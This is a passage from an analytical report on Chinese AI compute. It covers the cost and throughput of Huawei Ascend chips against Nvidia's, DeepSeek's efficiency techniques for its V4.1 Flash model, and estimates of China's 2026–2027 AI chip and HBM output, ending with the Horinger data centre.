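| Ascend 950DT, at twice that price | 266,000 yuan | 94 |
| B300 at the price abroad | up to 625,000 yuan | up to 82 |
| B300 at the price in China | 3 million yuan | 393 |

These periods are unrealistically short, because they assume 80% load day and night and leave out buildings, storage and staff. The comparison between the cards is more useful. For the same revenue, Ascend is far cheaper than Nvidia at Chinese prices but costs roughly the same at foreign prices, so most of its advantage comes from the difficulty of buying Nvidia's chips in China.

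A company needs 2.7 Ascend cards to earn as much revenue as it would from one Nvidia card. A low price per card is of limited help if the company can't get enough cards of either kind.

### MiniMax's results

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, released its M4 model on 3 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, many more than DeepSeek-V3, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax has optimised it for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, so M4 doesn't rely on a single Chinese supplier.

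In MiniMax's test, each Ascend 950DT generated 1,589 tokens a second while every user received 100 tokens a second, according to 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026). Each chip was therefore serving about 16 users at once. The newspaper reports that the chip's throughput was three times that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, but Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, describes the result as equal to rival models on the GB300.

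Either version compares two different models on two different chips, so it can't show that the Ascend chip is as fast as Nvidia's. By the newspaper's figures, the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's computing speed and half its memory. Most of the result is probably due to M4's design, since M4 needs far less KV cache per token than MiniMax's previous model and keeps much of the cache on solid-state drives. Testing M4 on both chips would separate the model's effect from the chip's. The result shows that a very large model can run at a useful speed on Ascend, and that DeepSeek isn't the only company able to do this.

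### CUDA's lead in developers and tools

CUDA's main advantage is the number of people who use it, and one company's success with one model doesn't remove that. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) quotes Liu Dingding, who says that most inference frameworks grew up around CUDA and that Huawei had to spend a lot of time adapting its own platform to them. A programmer with a CUDA problem can usually find a library, a debugging tool or an old discussion that helps, but far fewer people have had the same problem with CANN. In *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*, Amir (2026) asks whether programmers will switch at all.

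Companies may not need many CANN specialists to run inference on Huawei's chips. A finished model's parameters stay fixed, which Zhong argues in 科技日报 makes it easier to tune the software for particular hardware. The model also repeats the same few kinds of operation for every token, so a small team can tune the kernels for those operations once and use them for trillions of tokens. Usage is concentrated enough for this to matter, with V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handling about 40% of all tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of November. Other companies can also build on DeepSeek's published kernels.

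This argument is convincing for popular models with a stable design, but weaker for companies that run many small or unusual models, none of which has enough traffic to justify months of tuning. 钛媒体 notes that DeepSeek has optimised DeepInfer deeply only for V4.1 Flash and that DeepInfer's performance with other models is still unproven. CUDA also keeps its advantage in training and in research, where a team may test dozens of designs and discard nearly all of them.

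## How do Chinese models get more out of each chip?

Chinese developers have redesigned their models so that a chip does less work for each token. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, uses about 3% of its parameters for each token it writes. Its KV cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with about 70,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The redesign helps most with inference on long texts and much less with training. Companies that use Nvidia's GPUs benefit from it too. Cheaper tokens can also increase demand enough to outweigh the computing saved.

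| Technique | Chip limit it eases most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculating speed | All experts still take up memory, and tokens have to travel between chips |
| Compressed KV cache | Memory capacity and bandwidth | The model may lose detail from earlier text |
| Sparse attention | Calculating speed and memory bandwidth on long texts | The model may overlook a relevant passage |
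| Low-precision numbers | Memory capacity and bandwidth | Rounding errors |
| Drafting several tokens at once | Memory bandwidth | Wrong drafts waste calculation |
| Separating reading from writing | Calculating speed for reading, memory bandwidth for writing | The cache has to move between machines |

### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the experts for the current token and sends it to the few with the highest scores. MiniMax's M4 is the newest of these models with published figures, and it uses 66 billion of its 2,740 billion parameters per token:

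66 ÷ 2,740 ≈ 2.4%

The share has fallen by about half since V3:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 | 8 to read, 16 to write | 1.4% to read, 2.9% to write |
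| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2,740 | 66 | 2.4% |

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives enough detail to see where most of the 16 billion come from. Each of the model's 40 layers has 384 experts to choose from and one more that every token uses. An expert has about 35.4 million parameters, and a token uses seven experts per layer:

all experts: 385 × 35.4 million × 40 ≈ 545 billion

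experts used per token: 7 × 35.4 million × 40 ≈ 9.9 billion

Most of the other 6 billion belong to attention and other parts that every token passes through.

This design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 552 billion parameters have to stay in the chips' memory. The design also puts more load on the links between chips, because a token's experts are usually spread across several chips.

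DeepSeek reduced the waiting this causes by dividing the experts into small groups. While a chip calculates with one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the last. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) works out how fast the links have to be for the transfers to take no extra time. In V4 Pro, an expert performs 6 × *h* × *d* operations on a token, where *h* is the number of values that represent the token and *d* is the expert's inner width, 3,072. The chips exchange 3 × *h* bytes for this work. The links are therefore fast enough if

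calculating speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs up to 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its links would need to carry about 168 gigabytes a second in each direction, a sixth of their listed speed. Even if the links reach only part of their listed speed in a large supernode, they should rarely be the bottleneck when the chips process many tokens at once.

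Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has made the experts in its Kimi K3 model even more specialised. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, each token uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that all tokens share. K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the 16 chosen experts. If the system sends a separate copy to each expert, this halves the traffic, to about 57,000 numbers per token in each layer. K3 still puts more load on the links than V4 Pro, which sends about 43,000 numbers to its six chosen experts.

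### Compressed KV caches

V3 was already economical with its KV cache. For each token, every layer stores 576 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values that attention needs. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up

576 × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

70,272 bytes × 100,000 tokens ≈ 7.0 GB

A cache's size depends on how large each entry is, how many tokens share an entry, and how many layers keep their own entries. V3 had made each entry smaller. V4 also merged neighbouring tokens, storing one entry for every four tokens in some layers and every 128 in others.

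V4.1 Flash merges fewer tokens but shares entries between layers. Only four of its 40 layers create entries that cover the whole text, and the later layers reuse them. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, identifies these as layers 2, 8, 14 and 20. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, so the model keeps 2.5 entries per token. The settings in DeepSeek's report give the size of each:

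main entry: 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus scaling factors = 288 bytes

search key: 128 numbers at 4 bits, plus scaling factors = 68 bytes

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

890 bytes × 100,000 tokens = 89 MB

This matches DeepSeek's published figure of 890 bytes. Every layer also keeps separate entries for the last 128 tokens, which add about 2.6 MB regardless of the conversation's length.

V4.1 Flash's cache for the same conversation is therefore less than a seventieth the size of V3's. A group of chips with 40 GB of free memory could hold five such conversations with V3 and more than 400 with V4.1 Flash. Most of the saving comes from storing about 22 times fewer numbers, and the rest from using fewer bits for each.

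DeepSeek saves even more space on the solid-state drives where it keeps caches between requests. In V4, the separate entries for recent tokens took up nearly half of that space. With V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek keeps these entries off the drives and holds them in the servers' ordinary memory for only a few minutes. If they are missing when a user returns, the model rebuilds them from the last 128 tokens. The result is approximate, because an exact reconstruction would require 5,120 tokens. DeepSeek found a negligible effect on answer quality but warns that the method could still cause errors in untested cases.

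V4.1 Flash also keeps part of the model outside HBM, which is scarce in China. It has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which it searches with sequences of two to four tokens. The positions in the tables depend only on the text, so the service can fetch the data from a server's ordinary memory before the chip needs it. According to vLLM, the tables take up about 183 GiB, slightly more than two 950DT chips with 96 GB each could hold.

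### Sparse attention

With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with everything before it, so the work grows with the length of the text. In sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced before V4, a small component called an indexer first searches the text for the most relevant entries. For each earlier entry *s*, it calculates

score: I*ₛ* = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k*ₛ*) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k*ₛ*) + …

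where k*ₛ* is the entry's search key, the q's are short queries from the current token, and the w's are weights. The model then applies full attention only to the 512 entries with the highest scores and the last 128 tokens. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a layer with one entry per token reads about 0.6% of them. This saves both calculation and memory bandwidth.

The search itself still takes time, so V4.1 Flash lets most layers reuse an earlier layer's choices. In the second half of the model, only five of the 20 layers search. The first of these scores the whole text and selects up to 16,384 candidates, and the other four search only among those. For a text of one million tokens, the five layers calculate about 1.07 million scores for each new token instead of five million.

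As a result, the computation needed to write each token hardly depends on the length of the text. DeepSeek calculates that it rises by only a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 to one million tokens. With V3-style attention, the computation keeps growing with the length of the text, so an agent that rereads a long history benefits far more from the change than a user who asks a short question.

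### Low-precision numbers

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers and has since switched much of its models to 4-bit numbers. Its 4-bit format has only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. A scaling factor for each small group of numbers adjusts this range. DeepSeek uses rounded numbers in the last part of training so that the model's parameters adapt to the rounding errors.

The experts in V4 Pro have about 1.55 trillion parameters. They take up 1.55 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter but only about 0.82 at 4 bits, including the scaling factors. At 8 bits, storing them would take at least 17 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each, compared with at least nine at 4 bits, not counting space for the cache. Using 4 bits also means the chips fetch about half as much data each time they read an expert.

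Using 4-bit parameters doesn't necessarily make the calculation faster. V4's experts multiply these parameters by 8-bit data, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Future hardware could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek also compromised on number formats to support chips other than Nvidia's newest GPUs. For the search keys, it chose a common 4-bit standard to support as many kinds of hardware as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. The main cache uses a more accurate format, but the chip converts the data before calculating, so it doesn't need special circuits for it.

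### Drafting several tokens at once

V3 learned to predict more than one token ahead, and later models use the same idea to generate text faster. V4.1 Flash has a small drafting module called DSpark, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues developed at DeepSeek and Peking University (*DSpark*, 2026). It proposes five tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The full model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own.

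This works because writing leaves a chip's calculating units idle while they wait for data from memory. Checking several tokens at once puts that idle time to use. Suppose that the model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, provided it has accepted the ones before it. The average number of tokens per pass is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.7

At a probability of 50%, it is only about 2. The speed-up is smaller than these numbers because drafting takes time and the five tokens may need different experts, which the chips also have to fetch.

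Rejected drafts waste computation, which matters more when a chip has little idle time. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each draft is to be accepted and checks fewer tokens under heavy load. It probably improves the speed each user sees at quiet times more than it improves the total capacity of an overloaded service.

A service can also save computing power by having the model write less. V4.1 Flash has a reasoning effort setting that runs from 1 to 100. In DeepSeek's tests, raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight difficult benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but also made the model write roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. For routine work, a lower setting may save more computing power than many of the changes to the hardware code.

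### Separate reading and writing

Since V3, DeepSeek has used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and for writing answers. This keeps one user's long prompt from delaying everyone else's next token. DeepSeek's V4.1 report doesn't measure how much the separation saves.

V4.1 Flash extends this separation to the model itself. The first 20 layers, the encoder, read the prompt and also produce the cache entries that the other 20 layers, the decoder, will need. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the decoder, which is why the model uses 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Only the last 128 tokens of the prompt go through both halves. For 10,000 new tokens, the number of times a token passes through a layer is

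all 40 layers: 10,000 × 40 = 400,000

V4.1 Flash: 10,000 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 202,560

This nearly halves the work for a long document or long tool output, but saves nothing on a new message of fewer than 128 tokens.

The saving matters even though almost all of an agent's input comes from the cache. DeepSeek's figures for its Ascend service imply that about 78% of the cards process new input and 22% generate answers. If processing new input took twice as much calculation, the same traffic would need about 78 more cards for every 100, assuming that the speed at which a card processes input depends only on the amount of calculation.

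### Published savings and their conditions

Some of DeepSeek's savings come from timed tests, while the largest ones are calculations based on the model's design.

| Change | Saving | Conditions | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro compared with V3.2 | 73% less computation per token, 90% smaller cache | Text of one million tokens | Calculated |
| V4 Flash compared with V3.2 | 90% less computation per token, 93% smaller cache | Text of one million tokens | Calculated |
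| V4.1 Flash compared with V4 Flash | About 75% less cache in HBM, 88% less on drives | Same length of text | Calculated for HBM, same workload for drives |
| Experts in groups, with transfers during calculation | 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, up to 1.96 times for urgent work | Inference, compared with a well-optimised version without the overlap | Timed |
| Search scores at 16 bits instead of 32 | Selection of entries twice as fast | Finds 99.7% of the same entries | Timed |

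The comparisons at one million tokens show the new designs at their best. On a short prompt, attention takes little computation, and the total depends mostly on how many parameters each token uses. V4 Pro uses 49 billion and V3.2 uses 37 billion, so V4 Pro probably needs about a third more computation per token on a short prompt.

The timed results cover only parts of the system. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping data transfers with calculation on Nvidia and Ascend chips but published a single range for both, so the gain on Ascend alone is unclear. Multiplying the savings in the table doesn't give the total saving, because removing one bottleneck often exposes another.

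The gains in efficiency come with some loss of quality. DeepSeek describes the base version of V4.1 Flash, before the final stages of training, as fully on par with its predecessors, V4 Flash and V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat V4 Pro at writing code but scored lower on factual knowledge (42.3 against 55.2) and long documents (45.2 against 51.5). V4 Flash, which is closer to it in size, scored 44.7 on long documents, so there is no sign that the smaller cache hurt performance. This comparison isn't conclusive, because V4.1 Flash has more parameters than V4 Flash and DeepSeek trained it on more text.

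### Training gains less

Mixture of experts saves computation in training too, since each token uses only a few of the experts. Sparse attention also helps with long training texts. DeepSeek trained V4 with ordinary attention first and switched to sparse attention later, but used sparse attention from the start for V4.1 Flash.

Several of the largest inference savings don't carry over to training. During most of training, the model has to predict the next token at every position, so each token needs both the encoder and the decoder. This uses 16 billion parameters per token, even for text that the finished model could read with 8 billion. The 4-bit parameters don't make training much faster either, because DeepSeek's software keeps a 32-bit master copy, rounds it to 4 bits, and then converts it to 8 bits for the calculation.

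DeepSeek made other changes that affect only training. It trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the model's parameters, because the model learns faster and more stably with it than with the previous algorithm. DeepSeek also halved the data that chips exchange when they combine their corrections to the experts. But V4's new connections between layers made a typical training step take 6.7% longer, even after DeepSeek optimised them, and a method for preventing sudden errors added about 20% while it was active. DeepSeek's report doesn't state how much faster training became overall.

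A rough calculation shows that the total amount of training has grown despite these improvements. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, leaving out attention:

V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V4.1 Flash: 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴

V4 Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

V4 Pro took about three times as much computation to train as V3. DeepSeek used its more efficient designs to train larger models on more text, so it didn't need fewer chips for training.

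Inference savings help with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model generates many tokens at this stage, so generating them faster shortens it. DeepSeek uses DSpark and 4-bit parameters here. As training on agent tasks grows, inference efficiency will affect a larger part of the total cost.

### Does efficiency bring independence?

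None of these techniques depends on Chinese chips. NVIDIA's developer page *deepseek ai deepseek v4 flash 0731* lists V4 Flash as compatible with the B200, H200, H100 and H20. DeepSeek also published a version of its code for overlapping transfers and calculation that runs on Nvidia's CUDA. If a new model doubles the output of every chip, Huawei's chips remain as far behind Nvidia's as before. Even with all of these savings, an Ascend card on DeepSeek's service reads and writes V4.1 Flash's tokens at only 33 to 42% of the competing card's speed.

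Cheaper tokens may also increase demand. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, it linked the model's design to lower API prices and noted that cached input often makes up a large share of an agent's costs. Agents that keep working on the same code may read far more cached text than new text (Franzen, 2026). Low prices for cached text make it affordable to run an agent for hours, which uses many more tokens than a person in a chat.

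Economists call this a rebound effect. If the price and the computing power per token both halve, the need for chips falls only if usage less than doubles. V4.1 Flash's weekly tokens on OpenRouter grew 3.7-fold in about eight weeks. To handle 3.7 times as much of the same kind of work with the same chips, DeepSeek would have had to cut the computing power per token by 73%. The growth came after the new model's release, so the starting point already included the savings from its design.

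That growth doesn't prove that low prices caused the demand. V4.1 Flash was also better than V4 Flash, and some users probably switched from other models, which would reduce the need for chips elsewhere. If Liang Wenfeng was right that doubling the API price would hardly change usage, a price cut shouldn't make existing customers use much more either. The rebound is more likely to come from new uses that were too expensive before, which take longer to appear.

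DeepSeek has also replaced a larger model with a more efficient one. From 14 September, it sent all API requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, which does much less work per token because it uses a sixth as many parameters to read and a third as many to write. This was due to last until the release of V4.1 Pro, which was not among the releases DeepSeek (2026) listed up to 13 November. V4.1 Flash uses 38% fewer parameters than the smaller V4 Flash to read a token but 23% more to write one, so much of its advantage over that model comes from its smaller cache.

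The best argument that efficiency reduces reliance on US GPUs is that it makes weaker chips good enough for more work. With V3's design, a conversation of one million tokens would need about 70 GB of cache, almost three-quarters of the memory on a 96 GB Ascend 950DT. With V4.1 Flash, it needs less than 1 GB. Lower demands on the links between chips also make it easier to spread a model over many slower processors. DeepSeek's Ascend service gives each user about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for most purposes, although the competing card can serve more people at once. A company that can't buy Nvidia's GPUs gains more when weaker chips become good enough than one that can, because it had no good alternative before.

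This lets Chinese chips run more kinds of inference, but the number of chips still limits the volume. Suppose a company needs 20 trillion tokens a day and its Chinese chips can process 10 trillion, or half. If a new model triples that capacity to 30 trillion, the company no longer needs US GPUs for inference unless demand rises above 30 trillion. If demand grows 3.7-fold, as it did for V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, it reaches 74 trillion, and the Chinese chips can process only 41% of it.

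## How many AI chips can China make?

Chinese companies will probably make between 2.5 and 3 million AI chips in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, with as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will produce this year. The main limit on output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About a third of Huawei's chips this year use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

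### Making the processor

A chip factory uses light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for its most advanced chips. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To make a fine pattern with them, SMIC splits it into several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

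SMIC's most advanced mass-production process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs fits 224 million. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20% over N+3, and Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. Until then, Huawei has to get most of its gains from larger dies or more dies in each package.

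Larger dies reduce the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch's example is a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield, which means about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table uses the same defect rate for Huawei's AI chips, which have two processor dies each, and a standard 300 mm wafer.

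| Chip | Area of each die | Dies without a defect | Good dies per wafer | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 7 |

The 70% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the exact numbers. Smaller dies give Huawei more than three times as many chips from each wafer, which helps explain why it accepted a slower processor in the 950. Huawei can also sell some defective dies with the faulty cores switched off.

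Only 20% of Cambricon's dies were usable, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026, up from about 142,000 in 2025, but by October the estimate had fallen to about 300,000. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* had warned that SMIC's yields and the supply of HBM could limit production.

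SMIC can also make only a limited number of advanced wafers, according to the market research firm TrendForce, which considers N+2, the process before N+3, SMIC's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would start production as early as the end of that year and two more in 2026, according to investingLive's *China seeks to triple output of AI chips* (2025). Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple the country's output in 2026. They have doubled it, according to a later Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*.

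### High-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a memory company thins memory dies, stacks them, and joins the layers with thousands of vertical connections. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeded 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 54% of twelve-layer ones. Epoch thinks Huawei's current 950DTs have 96 GB of memory instead of the promised 144 GB because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can mass-produce eight-layer stacks more easily.

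CXMT was late to start making HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates, as cited by Epoch, that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the growth in 2026 will go into chips finished in 2027. XMC, a smaller company, makes about a tenth as much HBM as CXMT in Epoch's model. Epoch estimates that the two companies' HBM is enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year.

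Foreign memory has filled much of the gap. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million, and that 20% of chips fail in packaging. Huawei's earlier 910B has four stacks and its 910C has eight, so the stockpile works out as follows:

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

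left for 2026: 10.4 − 7.6 = 2.8 million stacks

chips these can supply: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

Epoch adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 left more of the stockpile unused. It infers the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out this year. It held about 208 million gigabytes, while the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM hold only 23 million gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had predicted that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips in one year and would be short of HBM the next.

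### Packaging and foreign equipment

Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a base of fine wiring. A mistake at this stage wastes parts that already work, and the loss grows with the size of the package. Still, China is strongest at this step, where companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch therefore treats HBM as the tightest limit, but notes that its output estimates would be too high if packaging or processors were scarcer.

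A chip that Chinese factories process from start to finish still depends on foreign equipment. SMIC's advanced lines use DUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. For stacking and packaging, Japan's Disco supplies machines that thin and cut wafers, Austria's EV Group supplies wafer bonders, and the Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond individual dies. Export controls don't cover most of this equipment, but they do cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with copper, which come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Chinese suppliers are catching up in some areas, and Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026. But China accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three months of that year, so for now Chinese customers are buying more foreign equipment.

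Huawei has also used processors from Taiwan. According to Epoch, Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary. Huawei's 910C contains TSMC processor dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to a teardown.

### Output in 2026 and 2027

Epoch converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The 910C lacks the right 8-bit format, so Epoch uses the chip's 16-bit speed instead. In the table, Epoch's chip counts are multiplied by about 0.5 for the Ascend 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

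| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably CXMT, slower memory in place of HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | about 870,000 |

The total is close to Epoch's 880,000. Chips with foreign memory provide about 42% of it and chips with Chinese HBM only 14%. The true total may be somewhat lower, because Epoch uses the 950's announced speed and the versions in Huawei's current products are slower. At the listed speeds of those versions, the total would be between 760,000 and 820,000.

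Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips this year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's share depends on what one counts:

by number of chips: 1.5 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 25%

by computing power: 0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8%

The average Nvidia chip this year is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip to 0.59, so comparing chip counts understates Nvidia's lead by a factor of more than six. Somala and Bye (2026) put the overall gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch's summary of its findings.

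ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that peak speed is also an imperfect measure. It leaves out memory, which matters most for generating answers. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei has about 0.5% of Nvidia's output by computing power but 1.4% by memory bandwidth. Peak speed can also make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is in practice, because immature software leaves more of an Ascend chip's speed unused.

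Some reports also confuse dies with chips. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That is enough for 800,000 chips, at two dies per chip. 송 reported in October 2026 that Huawei was likely to reach its target of 1.6 million chips. This figure probably does refer to chips, because Epoch's estimate and a Wall Street Journal report both put Huawei's output at 1.5 million finished units.

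For the other companies, Song gives about 1 million chips from Alibaba and Baidu together and 300,000 from Cambricon, for a national total of 2.9 million. These 1.3 million chips are much less powerful on average than Huawei's. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at about 80%, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The other companies' chips would then average about 0.17 H100s each, close to Nvidia's weakened H20.

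There are few solid figures for 2027, but Epoch's assumptions allow a rough estimate for chips with Chinese HBM. Because of the late start and the five-month delay, Epoch's model gives Huawei a quarter of what a full year at 30,000 wafers a month would. If CXMT's production grows steadily, the wafers for next year's chips will average about 32,000 a month. Epoch also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 70% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it:

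wafers for 2026 chips: 30,000 × 12 ÷ 4 = 90,000

wafers for 2027 chips: 32,000 × 12 = 384,000

Huawei chips in 2027: 240,000 × (384,000 ÷ 90,000) × (70 ÷ 75) ≈ 960,000

This estimate assumes the same yields as in 2026 and 96 GB per chip. With 144 GB per chip, it would be 640,000. Huawei will have made about 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, two-thirds of them with foreign memory. CXMT's rapid growth in 2027 may therefore do little more than replace the stockpile of foreign memory. Huawei could still increase its total output by making more chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM.

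### The report of 5 million chips wanted and 3.5 million available

In October 2026, 송 cited a Financial Times estimate that Chinese demand for AI chips would be well over 5 million in 2026, while supply would be at most 3.5 million. 송 also cited Morgan Stanley's forecast that China would spend $193 billion on computing infrastructure that year, about 21% of the US level.

The supply figure includes about 1 million chips made abroad, which leaves around 2.5 million made in China. 송 doesn't specify whether the foreign-made chips are Nvidia's or Chinese designs from foreign factories. At least some are probably Chinese designs, since the Chinese companies' expected output of 2.9 million is higher than the 2.5 million made in China.

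Both numbers include chips of very different speeds. If the missing 1.5 million chips were like Huawei's average chip, they would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, or roughly 350,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Demand is also harder to measure than supply, because customers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need.

Other evidence supports the direction of the estimate. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) cites a state-backed research academy's finding that demand for domestic AI computing power grew by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew by 128%. Chipmakers that can secure production capacity have little trouble finding customers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed its plans to sell AI chips abroad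 because it couldn't meet demand at home. The Financial Times expects demand to exceed 10 million chips in 2027.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Only two of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

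The estimate starts from satellite images. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The remaining four buildings had capacity for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the buildings were in use.

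Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% confidence interval for the chips' combined computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

Electricity isn't what holds China back. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy but well behind in semiconductors. The chips at Horinger turn that electricity into much less computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page on the site, puts its current power capacity for computers at 170 megawatts. A rack of 72 B300s needs roughly 140 kilowatts, and Cottier and Bye count each B300 as about 2.5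 H100s:

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt

B300 rack: 72 × 2.5 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 1,290 H100 equivalents per megawatt

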